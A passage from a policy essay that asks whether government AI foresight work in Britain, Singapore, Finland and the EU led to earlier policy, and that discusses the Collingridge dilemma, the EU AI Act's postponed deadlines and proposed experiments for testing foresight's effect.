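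This counts against direct influence but leaves room for indirect influence. Lord Vallance, who chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, was the government's chief scientific adviser, and so ran GO-Science, until 2023. The institute's staff worked on the scenarios, which may have changed their thinking. Its founding mission, quoted in IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", which is close to a foresight unit's job. But the institute tests real systems, and a minister will find it harder to ignore recent test results than a scenario about an imaginary model in 2029.

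ChatGPT explains much less about the EU, because the Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. Advisers again look more important than foresight units. The Commission appointed 52 outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI, and Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation in 2019 while seeking the Commission presidency. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the member governments and the European Parliament added one later. The governments negotiated their first version before ChatGPT came out and adopted it six days afterwards, so ChatGPT doesn't explain that version either. It probably helps explain the tougher duties for the most capable models, which came out of the talks in 2023.

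The case that foresight led to policy is slightly stronger for Finland's law on automated decisions, because MPs on the Committee for the Future had asked for limits years before. But the strongest push came from Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which objected that public bodies were automating decisions without a proper legal basis. The most visible effect of the Finnish foresight documents was that the government later adopted some of the MPs' proposals for how to write its own foresight document, the Report on the Future.

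### Framing and the kind of measure

Treating AI as steerable does not seem to have made governments act sooner. Britain had more detailed foresight than the EU on how AI might escape control, but the EU legislated first. Singapore's foresight staff mostly treated AI as an outside force, yet the country had a national strategy by the end of 2019, well over a year before Britain.

The governments' framing of AI matches the policies they chose better than it matches the timing of those policies. Singapore paid for training and issued voluntary guidance. Finland promoted adoption and skills. The EU, whose officials worried about rights and dependence, regulated its market. Britain built an institute to test for the dangers its officials had described.

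Even in this pattern, cause and effect may be reversed, with a government's power shaping how it frames AI. EU officials have good reason to think in terms of rules because they can regulate a very large market, while Singapore's much smaller market gives its officials good reason not to. Four governments that differ in size, law and wealth are too few to separate the effect of framing from the effect of power. Changes within one country are more informative, and in Britain both the framing and the funding changed in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release.

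### Delay inside the foresight units

The foresight units caused some of the delay themselves. GO-Science wrote its first scenarios for the November 2023 summit and dated the full report January 2024, but the report did not become public until 28 April 2025. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures renews its driving forces every three to five years, according to Parkash.

AI changes a great deal in that time. GO-Science reports that in March 2024 the best models could finish software tasks roughly 4 minutes long about half the time, and that by February 2026 they could do the same with 12-hour tasks. The task length grew about 180-fold, doubling about every three months.

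At that pace, the figure would have grown from 4 minutes to more than an hour by the time the first scenarios came out. If staff renewed a deck of driving forces after three years, the old deck would have been out of date by twelve doublings, a 4,000-fold increase. Even at the slower rate that Hobbs and colleagues used, a doubling every seven months, the figure would have grown 35-fold in three years.

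GO-Science warns that the benchmark covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same independence in real jobs. A model that fails half the time, for example, is too unreliable to run a water plant. The 12-hour figure is also imprecise because testers have few very long tasks to measure with, but this has a fairly small effect on the doubling time, which would be 3.5 months if the true figure were 6 hours and 2.7 months if it were 24 hours. A bigger uncertainty is whether the pace will last, which can't be judged from two measurements.

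A late document can still be useful. GO-Science had published short versions of its five scenarios in October 2023, and two of them already included something close to AGI by 2030, so a reader in April 2025 would not have found them too cautious about AI progress. Much of Singapore's deck covers ageing and land use, which hardly change in three years. Revising the AI entries more often than the rest would be a sensible remedy.

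### What studies have found

In a 2021 review of eight countries for the Government Office for Science, the School of International Futures looked for evidence that foresight affects policy. It found a "limited evidence base" on impact, most of it about single projects or units. Officials said they valued foresight but found it much harder to link a particular piece of work to a change in policy. The finding is more believable because the school trains governments in foresight and the office practises it, so both had reasons to hope for stronger evidence.

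The school's positive evidence is thin. It notes that Singapore, with its long foresight tradition, recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other nations. But Singapore also had very large financial reserves, which would have helped with or without scenarios. Studies of companies have linked mature foresight to better financial results, but profitable companies can also more easily afford a foresight team.

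The pandemic is a more troubling case because many governments had named pandemics as a major danger, and the school found that they then failed to act or to keep paying attention. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks since 2008, yet a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country was ill prepared. Ministers can neglect even clear, official and repeated warnings when they have more immediate problems to deal with.

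The school's interviewees blamed daily pressures and weak incentives. Its main advice was to involve policymakers in the exercises so that they feel some ownership of the results. By that reasoning, the health department's workshops with the British scenarios were more likely to change something than a report on a website. But GO-Science has not named a policy that a department dropped or rewrote because of them.

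Foresight may work mostly by changing what officials notice, which leaves few traces in a law or a budget. It could therefore have had an impact even though the evidence for one is limited.

### The case for waiting

A shorter lag has looked better so far, but some critics think governments should often take longer. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. People who favour early steering stress the difficulty of making changes later, while those who favour waiting stress how little is known at the start.

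They can cite the AI Act as evidence. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, which suits a program that screens job applications but not a general-purpose model. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but companies still lacked the technical standards and guidance needed to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU postponed the rules by sixteen months for some systems and two years for others. This required a new regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

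*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels mainly gave itself more time. This is an example of lock-in. Once companies have hired staff to comply with a law and officials have built careers on it, legislators find it easier to move a date than to rethink the approach.

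Waiting to regulate is better when the expected waste from a badly aimed rule exceeds the expected damage that acting now would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensing rule written today has a 50% chance of aiming at the wrong thing, in which case the country wastes £2 billion before Parliament repeals it. The expected waste is £1 billion. If the rule is well aimed, it prevents an accident that would cost £50 billion. Suppose also that Parliament would know after a year which rule to write. If *p* is the chance of the accident during that year, acting now prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × £50 billion × *p*, which equals the expected waste when *p* is 4%. The government should wait if *p* is below 4% and act if it is above. If the accident would cost £500 billion, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

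Waiting therefore makes sense for errors that a country can correct, such as a badly designed rule on recruitment software, but much less sense for losing control of a powerful system. The EU roughly followed this logic in 2026, perhaps by accident. ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU delayed the high-risk rules but did not change the AI Office's enforcement date.

The calculation also assumes that the government learns something while it waits. A government that cannot see what AI companies are doing may know little more after a year. Testing institutes and duties to report incidents provide that knowledge, cost little and are easy to change later. Britain had a testing institute from 2023, but in October 2026 it was still only considering how organisations might report near misses. Waiting to pass a full law may have had merits, but it is hard to see what Britain gained by waiting to introduce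 reporting.

An early law can also be useful because legislators can amend it. The EU's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models, but legislators could add them while the bill was still open. Britain had no AI bill when AI agents began to cause problems, so it had to use a cybersecurity bill instead.

### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would be a record of a decision that changed. Departments could write down what they plan to do before a scenario workshop, then record what they changed afterwards and why. GO-Science could collect these notes at little cost. Cabinet papers would also help, but Britain normally releases them after twenty years, so those on the 2023 summit will not be public until the 2040s. A public inquiry after a serious AI accident could get them sooner and ask ministers under oath which warnings they had read.

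GO-Science could run an experiment to test whether its AI scenarios lead to earlier policy. It could take forty policy teams whose work AI affects and choose twenty at random for a scenario workshop this year, leaving the others until next year. If the first twenty funded or drafted more protective measures than the others in the meantime, the scenarios would be the likely reason, because both groups would have read the same news about AI. To test the framing itself, half of the workshops could use scenarios in which Britain can influence the outcome, and the other half could use scenarios in which it can only adapt.

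Without an experiment, researchers should look for warnings that foresight units gave when AI was not in the news, and check whether funding or legislation followed before the next ChatGPT or DWP attack. A measure that cited such a warning and came before any public alarm would be good evidence that foresight made policy earlier. If a minister or official turned down a workable measure on the grounds that a foresight document had described AI as beyond the government's control, that would be evidence that the framing made policy later.
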